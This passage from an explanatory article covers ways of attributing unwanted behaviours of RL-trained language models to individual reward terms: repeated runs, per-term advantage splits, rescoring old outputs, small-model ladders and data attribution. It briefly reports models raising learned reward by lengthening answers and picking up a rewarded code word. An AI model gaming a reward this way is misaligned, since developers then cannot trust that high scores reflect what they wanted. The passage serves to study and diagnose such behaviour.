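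Knowing how much runs normally vary makes a single comparison more useful. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, a difference of 26 points between two runs is about six times the typical difference and very unlikely to be chance. If the standard deviation is 30 points, as in Nautiyal's three runs, a 26-point difference is not unusual. Developers can estimate the variation from smaller models, but it may change with model size. For example, Wang's auxiliary loss gave much more variable results at 8B than at 4B.

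A single run can refute some strong claims. If a model trained without the style reward clearly develops the same habit, the reward is not necessary, though it may still make the habit more common. Showing that the reward raises the rate requires repeated runs or a good estimate of how much the rate varies between runs.

### Splitting the value estimate by reward term

Several methods that need less compute than retraining can first narrow down which reward terms might be causing the behaviour. One is to train a separate critic for each reward term. Under a fixed policy, the expected return is the sum of the terms' expected returns, so the advantage of an action splits in the same way. If starting a joke has an advantage of +0.5, with −0.2 from the base reward and +0.7 from the style reward, then the style reward is currently reinforcing jokes while the base reward discourages them.

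GRPO has no critic, but its advantage can still be split by reward term. Each term's share is its score minus the group mean for that term, divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Recording these shares throughout training would show when a term first favoured the behaviour, even if the term has no visible effect later, as in Wang's collapsed agents.

However, these figures describe the policy that the full reward has produced so far. Without the style reward, the model would have written different answers and received different updates, so adding up the style reward's shares doesn't give the effect of removing it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) reports a related problem with dividing a value estimate among the agent's inputs. The results explain the estimate as a prediction but not how the inputs affect the agent's behaviour.

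### Scoring outputs that already exist

Developers can also score old outputs with each reward term, as OpenAI did in its audit of creature words. They get stronger evidence if they then edit out only the behaviour and score the outputs again.

Singhal and colleagues used existing outputs to estimate how much of the rise in the learned reward came from length. They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so changes other than length accounted for about 2% of the gain. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

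On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before training were similar in length to answers from after it, so those estimates are less reliable. More importantly, the estimates show where the extra reward came from after the model had learned to use length. If the reward model had ignored length, the trained model might have learned other ways to raise the score.

### Testing on smaller models

Small models make it practical to repeat training runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of models of increasing size for testing changes to pretraining. The developers accept a change only if it reliably saves computing time across the sizes and does not make training less stable. Testing reward terms at several sizes would also be sensible, because looking for a consistent trend is safer than relying on one small model.

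A trend across smaller models can fail to predict the behaviour of a larger one. With the prediction reward, Wang's agents first reached zero success at update 30 for the 1.7B model and update 85 for the 4B, but at update 65 for the 8B. A small model may also lack an ability that a side behaviour needs, so not finding the behaviour in a small model is weaker evidence than finding it.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

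Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a result, usually from their gradients. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) adapts this to reinforcement learning by measuring how each recorded action affects the next round of updates. An example can also have delayed effects, because it changes the policy that collects later examples. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found examples in a simulated moon-landing task that looked harmful at first but improved the final policy.

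Their method follows an example's influence through later updates. They tested it by removing sets of examples, retraining, and comparing the measured effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlations were about 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method. A correlation of 0.2 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and these tests covered only two rounds of training. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

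Nautiyal's experiment provides a test with a known cause, a bonus of 8 given to some early answers that contained the code word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal removed the answers that had received the bonus and retrained the model. Use of the code word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers made no difference. In the first run, the retrained model still used the code word in about 65% of tests, because a short round of supervised training had already taught it the association.

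The gradient methods did much worse at finding these answers. In the main experiment, they picked out the relevant training steps about four to five times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size alone did about as well without any information about the code word. Among the steps that had changed the model, no method did noticeably better than chance, so the methods had found when the model was learning but not which answers taught it the code word.

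Removing a training answer removes the influence of every reward term, because the answer's gradient depends on its total advantage, to which all the terms contribute. Finding the answers that caused a behaviour therefore doesn't identify the term responsible. To test one term, the developer has to keep the answers, recalculate their advantages without that term, and retrain the model. This is exact only for the first update, because the changed model would then have written different answers.
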